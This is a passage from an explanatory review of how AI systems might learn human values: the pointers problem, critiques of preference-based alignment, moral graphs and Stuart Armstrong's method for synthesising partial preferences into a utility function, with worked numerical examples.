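| A complete covering model can replace the person's real one | Theorem |
| Small errors in the assumed beliefs cause small errors in the return | Theorem in the 2024 version when there is no ambiguity, open for covering models |
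| People's features are weighted sums of a capable network's internal activity | Hypothesis with some experimental support |
| A modified network can reproduce a person's mistaken beliefs | Proposal |

The theorems also assume that people can report exact numbers and that value is a weighted sum of features, which fails for some preferences. If people give comparisons instead of ratings, the guarantee needs a further condition that Lang and Forré don't expect a foundation model's internal activity to meet. They ran no experiments, and the full proposal appears to be untested. They suggest testing it first with artificial raters whose features and beliefs are known.

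### The pointers problem

Correcting feedback for a person's beliefs, even with a perfect belief model, requires every feature the person cares about to have some true strength in the world. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this requirement can fail. People mostly value things they infer rather than sense directly, such as a stranger's happiness. Like Armstrong's partial preferences, these values are defined inside a person's model of the world. Yet people want the things themselves, not just to believe they have them, so someone who hopes a missing friend is happy wouldn't be satisfied by a convincing lie.

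Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of the worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country the news rarely covers. The person doesn't notice it in most of the pictures, and ranks a world low only when the picture includes a news report of mass graves. The system may conclude that they prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

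Asking the person to rank the system's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this, because they can't foresee all the consequences of an action, and some actions may not fit their model of the world at all. For example, genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern thinker's model of the world.

Watching what people do has its own limits, which a comment on the post shows formally. Suppose someone's utility u depends on hidden facts X. For any evidence o and action a, define

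$$u'(o,a) = E[u(X) \mid o, a]$$

This is the average utility the person expects, given the evidence and the action. The same actions maximise both u and u′, so we can't tell from behaviour whether someone cares that the friend is happy or cares only about evidence of it.

If the AI system uses the person's model of the world, it inherits their mistakes, but if it uses its own model, the things the person values may not exist in it. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, but an accurate model of the world probably contains no ghosts. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to the things in a person's model. Lang and Forré's covering condition assumes that a system's features can be translated into the person's, so it applies only where such a correspondence exists.

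An earlier paper, De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), proposed a way to find one for an agent that replaces its model of the world with a better model. The method matches states of the new model to states of the old one so that both predict similar results for each action, then gives each new state the utility of its match. A reviewer of Wentworth's post thought the two problems were very similar, except that Wentworth's involves translating from a person to a machine.

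### Does an AI need to share a person's beliefs?

Abram Demski, whose posts gave the problem its name, replied that designers shouldn't impose a translation from outside, because people have their own preferences about how to handle a mismatch between models. If an AI system believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, a person has good reason not to trust its plans, even if it has learned that person's values perfectly. Demski concluded that a system should learn people's prior beliefs as well as their values, or more exactly the beliefs they would endorse on reflection.

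The reviewer argues that a system with the same values and prior beliefs as a person can still do better than that person, because it can have better sensors and more computing power, and so draw conclusions the person couldn't reach alone. Wentworth agrees that people's preferences about translation matter, but still expects a general method to work in most cases and to report an error in cases like ghosts.

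A commenter named Richard suggested that an advanced AI would understand what people mean by their words, leaving only the problem of making it care. Wentworth replied that designers would still have to find the right concept inside the system to train it on that concept. Another commenter doubted that the system's concepts would match people's even when the words did. For example, a person who asks for a fusion generator probably assumes it will be safe, but the system's concept might cover only efficient fusion.

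The disagreement depends partly on how often different minds arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth thinks that many concepts, such as "tree", correspond to patterns that any good model of the world would include. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's inferred variables are guaranteed to be a function of another's, and proves that the guarantee is robust to small departures from those conditions. It also notes that people can communicate and that different AI systems develop similar concepts. This supports optimism about shared concepts like "tree", but the theorem doesn't establish that the concepts people value most meet the conditions.

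Other commenters thought that ghosts posed no real difficulty. Someone can want ghosts to be happy if they exist, and this preference has no effect if they don't. The reply described a harder case, in which a person justifies almost everything they value by saying that it pleases their ancestors, then learns that their ancestors are no longer there to be pleased. They might give up those values, keep them for other reasons, honour their ancestors in a more abstract sense, or drop only the values that make no sense without the ancestors. An AI system can't work out which of these they would choose just by correcting their beliefs.

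## Is preference the right thing to take apart?

A preference shows what someone would choose but not why. For example, a woman's preference for honouring her ancestors doesn't show whether she would continue after learning that they aren't watching. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, notes that most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that following people's preferences also means following their values. Several researchers reject this assumption and want AI systems to learn about the mechanisms in the brain that produce preferences, the kinds of value people hold, or the reasons people act on.

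### Concepts with feelings attached

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objects that the standard idea of a preference treats the mind as a black box. In one test of self-control, a child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and gets the treats on the tray she doesn't point to. Three-year-olds often point to the five, even though they understand the rule. Someone who looked only at their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

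Treating preference as a black box also gives no guidance when the world changes. American law once gave landowners everything above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 1946. Sotala suggests that this was acceptable because landowners lost little that mattered to them, while everyone gained a new way to travel. Nobody could work that out from knowing only that people preferred ownership to extend upwards for ever.

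His alternative starts from the value function in reinforcement learning, which scores each situation by the discounted rewards a person can expect from then on. Suppose that seeing a friend gives a woman a reward of 10, and her discount rate is 0.9. Sitting in the café where they are about to meet is worth 9, and waiting for the bus to the café is worth 8.1, although neither gives any reward itself.

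On Sotala's account, the brain groups situations that lead to similar rewards under one concept and stores their value at least partly as a good or bad feeling about that concept. Human values are concepts of this kind that people have come to care about for their own sake. For example, the woman might still love the café after her friend moves away. An AI system would learn what a person finds rewarding, map that person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes.

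Feelings about a concept predict behaviour. In studies that Sotala cites, high-school students' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much the students engaged in those behaviours, and adults' feelings about nuclear power predicted their support for it independently of their general worldview. Feelings also change with a person's or animal's needs, as a value function should. Rats usually dislike an intensely salty taste, but when they are short of salt they both want and like it.

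This evidence links feelings to value but doesn't show that values are made of concepts and feelings. Wanting and liking also depend on separate processes in the brain. Sotala concentrates on liking because of the intuition that wanting something without liking it is closer to a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture, but it is also a normative assumption, and it fits some cases badly. For example, a man may deeply value nursing his dying father without enjoying any of it.

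Sotala acknowledges that he had not considered the neuroscience in depth, that the brain may contain several reinforcement learning systems, and that his framework did not yet make new predictions. The brain may also lack a single value function for an AI system to read, since more neurons in Perkins and Rich's monkeys tracked single attributes than overall value.

### Shards and words

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, describes human values as many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active in particular contexts, rather than as a single map of values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend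 or tell a joke. This creates a "friendship-shard", which pushes the person to spend time with the friend whenever the friend is nearby.

The theory could explain Ana's evenings without assuming that she has a fixed ranking of television and friends. Her sofa activates one shard, and her friends at the door activate another. To describe her values, an observer would have to learn which contexts trigger which influences and how strong each influence is. The Alignment Forum's page on *shard theory* suggests that some shards may be sophisticated enough to negotiate with each other, which might explain weakness of will.

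However, an ordinary reward function that includes "friends at the door" as a feature would predict the same behavior. Researchers would have to find shards in the brain to tell the two accounts apart, and the theory has no precise mathematical definition to guide the search. Its best support comes from the general psychology of learning. In the blog post *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compares the theory with research on people and finds that it resembles conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on learning. For example, a woman who hears that the oysters she enjoyed last night were contaminated may stop liking oysters even though she didn't get ill.

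Shard theory also assumes that the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch. Twin studies find that genes account for part of the variation in people's values. Genes could affect values by changing what people find rewarding, so this finding is compatible with the theory, but it means that a record of someone's experiences wouldn't be enough to explain their shards.

A more speculative hypothesis gives language and culture a larger role. In this view, people learn concepts like "fair" and "disloyal" from what others say, much as a language model learns from text, and then attach good or bad feelings to them. These feelings can spread between concepts that people often hear together, which might be why opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to correlate. If so, a language model trained on human writing should contain many of the relevant concepts, and researchers could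 look for values in its internal activity. Some studies have found similarities between that activity and activity in the brain's language areas. But this doesn't show that the brain uses these concepts to decide what matters, and the hypothesis can't account for the salt-starved rats, because rats don't have language.

### Different kinds of value

A vegan may avoid meat for her health, on principle, or because she is allergic to it. An ordinary utility function gives meat a low score in all three cases, but the reason matters when circumstances change. If a company grew meat in a laboratory without harming animals, a vegan with ethical objections might eat it, but one with an allergy still couldn't. Some writers on AI safety therefore argue that a system should learn what kind of value is involved, as well as its weight.

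Kinds of value also differ in how people trade them off. Suppose two dinner guests each turn down $20 to eat a pork chop. One dislikes the taste, and the other's religion forbids it. If eating it is as bad for the first guest as losing $30, she would accept $40. The second might refuse any amount. A weighted sum with finite weights always implies some price, so it can match the second guest's refusals only up to a certain offer. A better model might treat the taboo as a constraint and weigh tastes only among the dishes it allows.

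Preferences also differ in ways that affect how a system should learn them. People have little reason to mislead anyone about whether they like aisle seats, but when asked about politics or religion, they may give the answer their neighbours expect. Someone's taste in films can change within a year, while religious beliefs often settle after adolescence. Accounting for these differences could help a system determine how much weight to give an answer and when to ask again.

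Psychologists have studied many of these differences, but their work doesn't show that labelling values by kind would improve value learning. A system with enough data might learn the differences without labels. A list of kinds would still help with testing, because a system that handles tastes in food and films well may handle taboos badly.

Formal taxonomies are meant to make such lists precise enough for a computer. A typical one places general values at the top and more specific versions beneath them, ending in conditions that a program can check. For flatmates, "fairness" might be specified as "everyone does equal hours of housework" or as "whoever has more free time does more". The taxonomy makes explicit how these versions differ, but a system still has to find out which one the flatmates accept.

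### Reasons instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make the broadest case against treating preferences as basic. They challenge four claims, and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them:

1. People act, at least roughly, to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to this standard.
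3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use hard choices as one argument against the utility function. Under a utility function, any two options are either exactly equal or one is better. But someone may have to choose between severe poverty in a democracy and a secure life in a country without political freedom, and find neither option better. The options aren't equal either. If they were, an extra $10 a year would make life in the democracy the better option, and it usually wouldn't. No utility function can represent this pattern. They cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

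A utility function could still be a good approximation. The paper accepts this for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people will trade quality against cost. The approximation gets worse as a system's responsibilities expand into areas where people can't or won't make such trades.

The usual defence of expected utility as a standard is that others can exploit anyone who departs from it. Suppose an agent can't rank a job in Paris against one in Rome, and still can't if the Paris salary is cut slightly. It might swap the Paris job for the Rome job, then swap back at the lower Paris salary, and end up worse off. But it can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use this reply, which comes from earlier work on decision theory, to argue that a rational agent can have gaps in its preferences. They add that expected utility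 theory explains how to pursue preferences but not whether those preferences are worth pursuing.

They object to serving one person's preferences because these change with learning, context and social pressure. A system that aims to satisfy someone's present preferences may manipulate them, and one that waits for better-informed preferences may find that these conflict too. They also point out that raters who compare chatbot answers are often judging how well the chatbot does its job, rather than reporting what they want for themselves, because the instructions ask which answer is more helpful or less harmful. In another of their examples, most users say that they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories, but this doesn't show whether they think it should write them.

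They conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. They favor this over combining everyone's preferences, partly because people may find it easier to agree on rules than on a single ranking of all outcomes. A good assistant, for example, would admit uncertainty about what someone wants, leave hard choices to them and refuse to harm others on their behalf.

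Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling human decisions in three steps. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs the results against each other where possible, and then acts. Someone choosing a care home for his father might judge each home's kindness, safety and distance, and only then form a preference, or fail to form one. The components in this model are the standards and the method of weighing them. An AI system could try to infer both from people's decisions, and the researchers suggest that language models may also help, because these models learn from text how people use words like "helpful".

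These standards are more complicated than simple features. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with the rest of its field, and judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do. Still, some existing models come close to this design. Laguna and colleagues' reward model, for example, already keeps its named concepts separate from their weights. It mainly lacks a way to leave two answers unranked and an explanation of why it uses those weights.

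Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a critical review and a research agenda, not a decisive argument for any single claim. They did not test experimentally whether the three-step model predicts people's decisions better than a utility function does.

### What people pay attention to

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect values directly. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice and considers part of living well. Suppose someone is choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend. The restaurant has to be open, but that is only a practical requirement. If she also looks for one quiet enough for an intimate conversation, this reflects something she values.

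They tested the idea on 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. The study then had three stages:

1. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If someone began with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices in their own life and what they had paid attention to. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit.
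2. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
3. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that context. They call the resulting network a moral graph.

PageRank, a ranking method, then picked out the wisest values for each context. It counts chains of arrows as well as direct votes, so if participants think that B improves on A and that C improves on B, the votes for B over A also count towards C.

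The final graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. Nearly all participants (97%) produced a values card, in a median time of 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly in the graph. These figures are high for a subject as divisive as abortion, and they suggest that slogans can hide values that opponents respect.

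But approval doesn't show that the cards are accurate. Someone may like an eloquent description of her values even if it has little to do with how she decides. GPT-4 also wrote the stories, and the researchers prompted it to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. One check would be to write equally convincing stories in which the same people move in the opposite direction, and see whether participants still prefer the original change.

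When participants chose values for their scenario from a mixed set, they picked cards written for that scenario 38.2% of the time and cards written for other scenarios 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are too general to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about homework. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the graph, so the study can't show which values would produce better answers.

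### Richer models of value

The same three researchers later joined Zhi-Xuan and others in a more general proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025). It calls for "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and record how values relate to each other and to people's reasons. In a list of preferences, someone who puts work before relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Economists sometimes exclude choices that people make under conditions such as addiction, but Edelman and colleagues argue that a list of preferences can't show which conditions to exclude, so economists have to decide that on some other basis.

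They also think that written principles, which some developers use to guide chatbots, are too loose. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean providing the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them. Another problem is that when a person describes their values in a long conversation with an AI system, it becomes hard to separate their earlier beliefs from the system's suggestions. This also applies to GPT-4's interviews for the moral graph, although its questions about personal choices may reduce the risk. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

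In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. 82% of the papers used preferences to stand in for values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Only 3% gave a thick description, which they define as one that places values in their social setting.

The way Smart and colleagues chose the papers probably raised some of these figures. They started with four influential papers and collected later work that cited them. Three of the four have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences. The survey describes one dominant line of research better than everything written on AI and values.

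### The case for keeping preferences

Preferences have a practical advantage because researchers can record them in the same way for millions of people and test whether they predict later choices. Richer ideas of value are harder to apply consistently. In Smart and colleagues' survey, two of the researchers classified each paper using categories the team had designed. They agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, but only 52.8% of the time on whether its idea of value was thick or thin. Adjusted for chance, the second figure is close to zero. Classifying papers isn't the same as measuring people's values, but a developer who wanted to train a model on thick values would need labels that people could agree on.

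Every alternative also has to reach the AI system through something that people do, say or show.

| Proposed component | What a system could learn it from |
|---|---|
| Concepts with feelings attached | Reported feelings, bodily or brain responses, and choices |
| Shards | Behaviour in many different contexts |
| Kinds of value | Which trades people accept or refuse |
| Standards for evaluating options | Decisions, judgements and written language |
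| What people pay attention to | Interviews and votes on which value is wiser |

Some of this evidence itself consists of preferences. Each arrow in the moral graph, for example, comes from people's comparisons of two values, so it records a meta-preference that most of them share. Partial preferences also include some of the context that critics say an ordinary list of choices lacks.

The defence has a limit, because preferences are only evidence of what people value. A doctor learns about an infection from a patient's fever, but lowering the fever won't necessarily cure the infection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would likewise keep preferences as information about people's values, but would not make satisfying them the goal.

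The reasons people give can mislead as well. In a study that Sotala describes, participants condemned a story about consensual incest between adult siblings, often citing the risk of birth defects, even though the siblings had used two forms of contraception. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt concluded that people usually reach a moral judgement first and find reasons for it afterwards. A system that relied on the participants' stated reasons would wrongly predict that they would approve once the risk was gone.

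Predictions about changed circumstances could therefore test both sides. Suppose two systems learn from the same vegan's shopping, and one also records her explanation that she avoids meat for the animals' sake. They may predict next week's groceries equally well. When the shop starts selling laboratory-grown meat, the system with her explanation will predict better if it is her real reason, and worse if she settled on it only because it sounded the most respectable.

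## How can the components be put back together?

A vegan may care about animals, her health, the price of food and how it tastes. A system that has learned about all four must still combine them before it can shop for her. A weighted sum works for comparing flats, because every flat has the same list of features. Partial preferences are harder to combine, since each comes from a different mental model, covers only a few situations and may contradict the others.

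Armstrong's 2019 proposal includes a procedure for turning one person's partial preferences into a single utility function. He aims for an adequate result, not an ideal one, and sets a default for each step so that the procedure always produces an answer.

### The steps

1. **Group.** A system puts similar partial preferences together, such as wanting a friend along at the cinema and wanting company at dinner.
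2. **Extend.** It turns each group into a ranking of all possible worlds, but only in the respect the person had in mind. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become a dislike of violence and theft everywhere.
3. **Normalise.** It puts the rankings on a common scale.
4. **Weight and add.** It multiplies each ranking by how strongly the person feels and adds up the results.
5. **Adjust.** Meta-preferences, such as "I want to be more generous", raise or lower the weights, and the system combines the preferences again.

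Armstrong expects that adding preferences together will resolve most contradictions, because few preferences are exact opposites. Someone with both kind and violent urges could satisfy both by doing charity work and playing aggressive online games.

Normalising is necessary because utility functions have no natural scale. Doubling every number in one of them leaves its ranking unchanged but doubles its influence on a sum. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview, Armstrong said he had found no method with all the formal properties he wanted. He was using mean-max normalisation, which gives the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0:

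$$\hat{U}(x) = \frac{U(x) - \text{mean}(U)}{\max(U) - \text{mean}(U)}$$

Suppose a man is choosing between 11 towns for a holiday. He would love to go to Lisbon and finds the others equally good, so Lisbon scores 1 and each of the others −0.1. He also wants to avoid the town where his ex-wife lives, so that town scores −10 and each of the others 1. If she lives in Lisbon and both preferences have the same weight, Lisbon scores 1 − 10 = −9 and every other town scores −0.1 + 1 = 0.9.

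Armstrong defends this imbalance in *Toy model piece #2*. The wish to avoid one town nearly always prevails, but it rules out only that town, while the wish for Lisbon would rule out ten. However, the scores also depend on how many towns are on the list. With 101 towns, the ex-wife's town would score −100, although the man's feelings about her hadn't changed. Someone therefore has to decide which worlds count as possible before the system can calculate an average.

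### Why plain addition failed

Armstrong's first version normalised each partial preference separately and added them up. He found that this goes wrong in a simple case, where a traveller prefers Athens to Bergen, Athens to Cork, Bergen to Cork, Bergen to Dublin and Bergen to Essen, all equally strongly. Each comparison adds 0.5 to the city she prefers and subtracts 0.5 from the other.

| City | Comparisons won | Comparisons lost | Plain addition | Revised method |
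|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Bergen | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cork | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.67 |
| Dublin | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Essen | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |

Athens and Bergen tie, even though she prefers Athens in their only direct comparison. If she also preferred Bergen to Frankfurt, Bergen would overtake Athens. The Borda count has a similar weakness, because an option can rise by beating weak rivals.

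Plain addition also counts some information twice. Her preference for Athens over Cork already follows from her preferences for Athens over Bergen and Bergen over Cork. Those two alone would put Athens 1 point above Cork, but stating the third doubles the gap to 2.

The revised method looks for the utilities that best fit all the comparisons together. If preference i ranks option $H_i$ above option $G_i$ with weight $w_i$, the method minimises

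$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(w_i - (U(H_i) - U(G_i))\big)^2$$

Each preference acts like a spring that pushes or pulls two options towards a certain distance apart. The preference's weight sets both that distance and the spring's stiffness. In the example every spring has a length of 1, but if Athens is 1 above Bergen and Bergen is 1 above Cork, Athens must be 2 above Cork. The best compromise puts 0.67 between neighbours and 1.33 between Athens and Cork. Extra wins for Bergen no longer bring it level with Athens.

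Using one weight for both purposes assumes that people insist most on the differences they think are largest. Armstrong believes this is usually true of humans. There are exceptions, such as a manager who insists on hiring one applicant despite thinking her only slightly better than the others.

### A robot with contradictory preferences

Armstrong tried the whole procedure on an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes, called rubes, and blue eggs, called bleggs, into bins. The robot gives slightly different answers when the same question is worded differently, so each weight is an average.

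| Comparison | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |

These weights are inconsistent. They make the right bin 12 better than the floor and the floor 12 better than the wrong bin, so the right bin should be 24 better than the wrong one, but they make it 20 better.

Let a rube be worth a in the right bin, 0 on the floor and −a in the wrong bin. The method then minimises

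$$20\,(20 - 2a)^2 + 2 \times 12\,(12 - a)^2$$

The answer is a = 10.46, which lies between the 10 implied by the first comparison and the 12 implied by the other two. The same calculation for bleggs gives 8.60. The robot therefore cares slightly more about rubes, so it should choose a rube if it has time to sort only one object.

The robot also has weaker preferences about the conveyor belt that brings the objects in. It prefers a rube on the floor to a rube on the belt, with a weight of 2, and dislikes any object moving a step along the belt, with a weight of 1. Its weights for bleggs are 3 lower than for rubes, so its weight for preferring a blegg on the floor to one on the belt would be −1, which Armstrong treats as no preference.

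As a result, nothing connects the value of a blegg on the belt with its value anywhere else. By default, unconnected groups get the same average, which is 0 here. A blegg therefore scores 2 when it enters on the belt and falls to −2 when it leaves the room. The common-sense scores would be 0 and −4. When a reader asked why the averages should be equal, Armstrong answered that there was no information to distinguish the groups.

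The robot's meta-preferences then change the weights. The first, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences about bins should matter, so it reduces both belt preferences to zero and removes the odd scores. The second, with a weight of 1, is that the robot should treat rubes and bleggs alike, so it lowers each rube weight by 1 and raises each blegg weight by 1. Recalculating gives 9.84 for rubes and 9.22 for bleggs. If the second meta-preference had a weight of 1.5, they would be equal.

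A meta-preference can also be about the procedure itself. If the robot wants uncertain preferences to count for less, subtracting each weight's standard deviation, a measure of how much the robot's answers vary, changes the values to 9 and 8.40. The final utility function combines these with the earlier values, so the designers have to decide how much weight to give the default procedure relative to the robot's wish to change it.

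The example shows the arithmetic works, but Armstrong made up the weights and assumed the system already had the robot's definitions of "rube" and "bin". He also assumed machine learning would identify which differences between answers were noise. A reader pointed out that people have trouble using a scale consistently when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and may not notice the inconsistency. A system that used their ratings unadjusted would start with the wrong weights.

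### Preferences about oneself

Wanting to understand black holes is different from wanting somebody to understand them. Armstrong calls the first an identity preference, because it concerns what sort of person someone is. He thinks such preferences are more fragile than preferences about the world, and that a sum could sacrifice one of them completely to satisfy another. By default he would therefore combine them with a soft minimum, a smooth formula that stays close to the lowest score:

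$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(e^{-\lambda V_1} + e^{-\lambda V_2}\right)$$

Here $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the scores on two identity preferences, and a larger λ brings the result closer to the true minimum. Suppose a woman wants to be both honest and kind. A blunt remark scores 10 for honesty and 0 for kindness, while a tactful one scores 4 for both. The blunt remark ranks higher if the scores are added, by 10 to 8, but the tactful one ranks higher under the soft minimum with λ at 1, by about 3.3 to 0.

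The sorting robot could also have an identity preference, such as wanting to contribute at least as much as another robot it works beside. Armstrong represents this roughly as the smaller of 2U and U + U′, where U is the robot's own contribution and U′ is its colleague's. When U is 3 and U′ is 5, the result is 6. One more unit from the robot raises this to 8, but one more from its colleague changes nothing. Once the robot has caught up, it no longer minds which of them does the work.

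The soft minimum is only a default. Armstrong holds that the person's own view of how to trade one preference against another should ultimately take precedence.

### Why a utility function at all?

Armstrong accepts that human preferences are far from forming a utility function, but he wants one mainly for stability. Someone who trades chocolate mousse for cherry pie, then cherry pie for maple pie, may end up with a dessert that depends on the order of the offers. An AI system whose goals depended on such accidents of ordering could drift in directions that nobody chose. He also expects people to move towards consistent preferences as they gain more control over their own minds, and points to investment bankers who have largely trained themselves to maximise expected money.

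If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that an agent with gaps in its preferences can still avoid pointless losses, it might be stable enough without a utility function.

Armstrong's other defence is that utility functions are versatile. A function that scores whole histories can represent "never break a promise" by giving 1 to histories without broken promises and 0 to the rest, and it can represent tastes that depend on the order of events. This makes it hard to find behaviour that no utility function fits, but it also weakens the argument, because having a utility function then guarantees little about how a system will behave. Also, if a person does not rank two lives, the synthesis has to add a judgement that the person never made.

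A reader of the proposal gave another reason to doubt that a utility function was the right kind of object. Designers may want a system to accept correction, which is a property of how it makes decisions. A utility function over states of the world can express this property only through several translations, each of which could introduce errors. The reader still agreed that some formal synthesis was necessary and that a utility function was one possible result.

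### When a concept stops applying

The second step, which extends a preference to every possible world, relies on concepts that may fail outside familiar settings, as "natural" does for food. A shopper who wants natural food might object to a genetically engineered crop, but a breeder might produce the same crop by ordinary selection. She would accept the bred crop if her objection is to the laboratory technique, but not if she is wary of people redesigning plants at all.

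The sorting robot has the same problem when purple cubes arrive. It could ignore them, count each as half a red cube, or put them in an intermediate bin. All three policies give the same results for every red cube and blue egg it has sorted so far. If the objects become stranger, with some alive and others floating, a cautious robot might value a button that stops them from arriving, because it can't tell whether letting them pass counts as a mistake.

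Armstrong later tried to make a system recognise such breakdowns and respond sensibly. In episode 18 of AXRP (2022), a podcast hosted by Daniel Filan, he calls the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal "model splintering". Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend those concepts beyond the point where they break down.

Armstrong's example is a system trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". During training, a reward for the face and a reward for the word are indistinguishable, but once the system can change the words, the two rewards can differ. Armstrong's method has the system generate both possible goals instead of settling on one. Unlabeled pictures that pair a smile with "sad" can help, because they show that the face and the word can vary independently, even if nobody has marked which one matters.

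Some concepts have one obvious successor. For example, a car in a new colour is still a car. Other concepts have several, such as "temperature", which now has both a definition in physics and a meaning based on how hot people feel. Armstrong also cites the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extension of a moral concept, although it went well beyond what the writers intended.

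When several extensions remain, he suggests a cautious mixture with diminishing returns, such as adding the logarithms of their scores. If a system has ten units to divide between two possible goals, an even split scores ln 5 + ln 5 = 3.2, a split of nine and one scores ln 9 + ln 1 = 2.2, and giving everything to one goal scores minus infinity.

Filan objected that the possible goals might be exact opposites. Suppose he wants a high bank balance. Everything he has done so far fits the goal of always wanting one, but it also fits the goal of wanting a low balance once the Bitcoin blockchain, a growing public record of transactions, reaches a certain length. Averaging these two goals gives indifference to money.

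Armstrong replied that a cautious mixture was only a placeholder and that it doesn't work for strictly opposed values. But he thought a system should ignore a sudden reversal unless something in the person's behaviour hinted at it. He added that strange departures tend to cancel out. If one possible goal gives human life no value and another gives it twice its original value, their average is the original value. But a goal that completely reversed the value of life would need an equally probable goal that tripled it to balance it.

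Filan kept asking what would set those probabilities. Armstrong compared the question to the problem of induction, the puzzle of why we should expect the future to resemble the past. He appealed to simplicity, to the absence of such reversals in people's other values, and to meta-preferences, since most people would say they don't want their values to flip. He acknowledged that using people's statements as evidence requires assumptions about how statements relate to values. Concept extrapolation therefore still needs a normative assumption, though in a different place.

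### Would a rough synthesis be safe?

Any real synthesis would be approximate, but Armstrong argues that it could still avoid disasters. People can easily see that ending all human contact because relationships sometimes cause pain would conflict with their other preferences, so a very intelligent system should detect the conflict too. A broad preference such as "don't kill everyone" would also count against any disastrous plan that narrower preferences accidentally favored.

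He expects small errors in the weights to matter little. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he considers mixing two moral theories, one that values people's total well-being and one that values their average well-being. A powerful AI system might create very different worlds depending on whether the first theory's weight is 45%, 50% or 55%, but if the even mixture isn't disastrous by human standards, he thinks the others shouldn't be either.

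A synthesis can tolerate a slightly wrong weight much better than a missing preference. The recommendation system whose four attributes compete for limited attention illustrates this. With equal weights, the best total is 20. If two weights are too low and two too high, in a ratio of 45 to 55, the system chooses levels of about 4.5 and 5.5, and the total falls only to 19.9. But if it leaves out one attribute, the total can't exceed 17.3.

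Small errors in the weights can have extreme effects when resources trade off one for one. Suppose a system divides 100 hectares between homes and woodland, and assigns each use a fixed value per hectare. If the weights are 55 for homes and 45 for woodland, it will build homes on all 100 hectares. Most people would value the last hectare of woodland more than the hundredth hectare of homes, so the synthesis has to capture diminishing returns as well as the average importance of each use.

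Another reader questioned the appeal to the AI's intelligence. If designers run the synthesis first and then give the AI the finished utility function, its intelligence can't correct the synthesis. Armstrong's argument works only if the system aims at the ideal synthesis and treats its current version as an estimate. The reader asked how to give a system that aim, and how anyone could be confident that even the ideal synthesis would capture what people care about. Armstrong pointed to the definitions in his proposal and agreed that both questions needed more research. He had also warned that arguments of this type require care.

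### Does the procedure need philosophy?

A reader who values positive conscious experience objected that nobody knows how to extend this preference to all possible worlds. To do so, a system would have to judge whether any given physical object contains a mind that is having a good experience. People deal with such questions by doing philosophy, and the reader doubted that standard machine learning could deal with them. Armstrong thought the difficulty was part of the earlier problem of working out what a person's concepts refer to, but agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it.

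Meta-preferences raise a similar difficulty. A commenter on Armstrong's post *A theory of human values* gives the example of the philosopher William MacAskill. If MacAskill works out his values through philosophy, extracting his meta-preferences seems to require learning how he does philosophy. One answer in the discussion is to simulate him until he thinks he has found a good method. But this relies on long reflection, which Armstrong's short hypothetical questions are meant to avoid.

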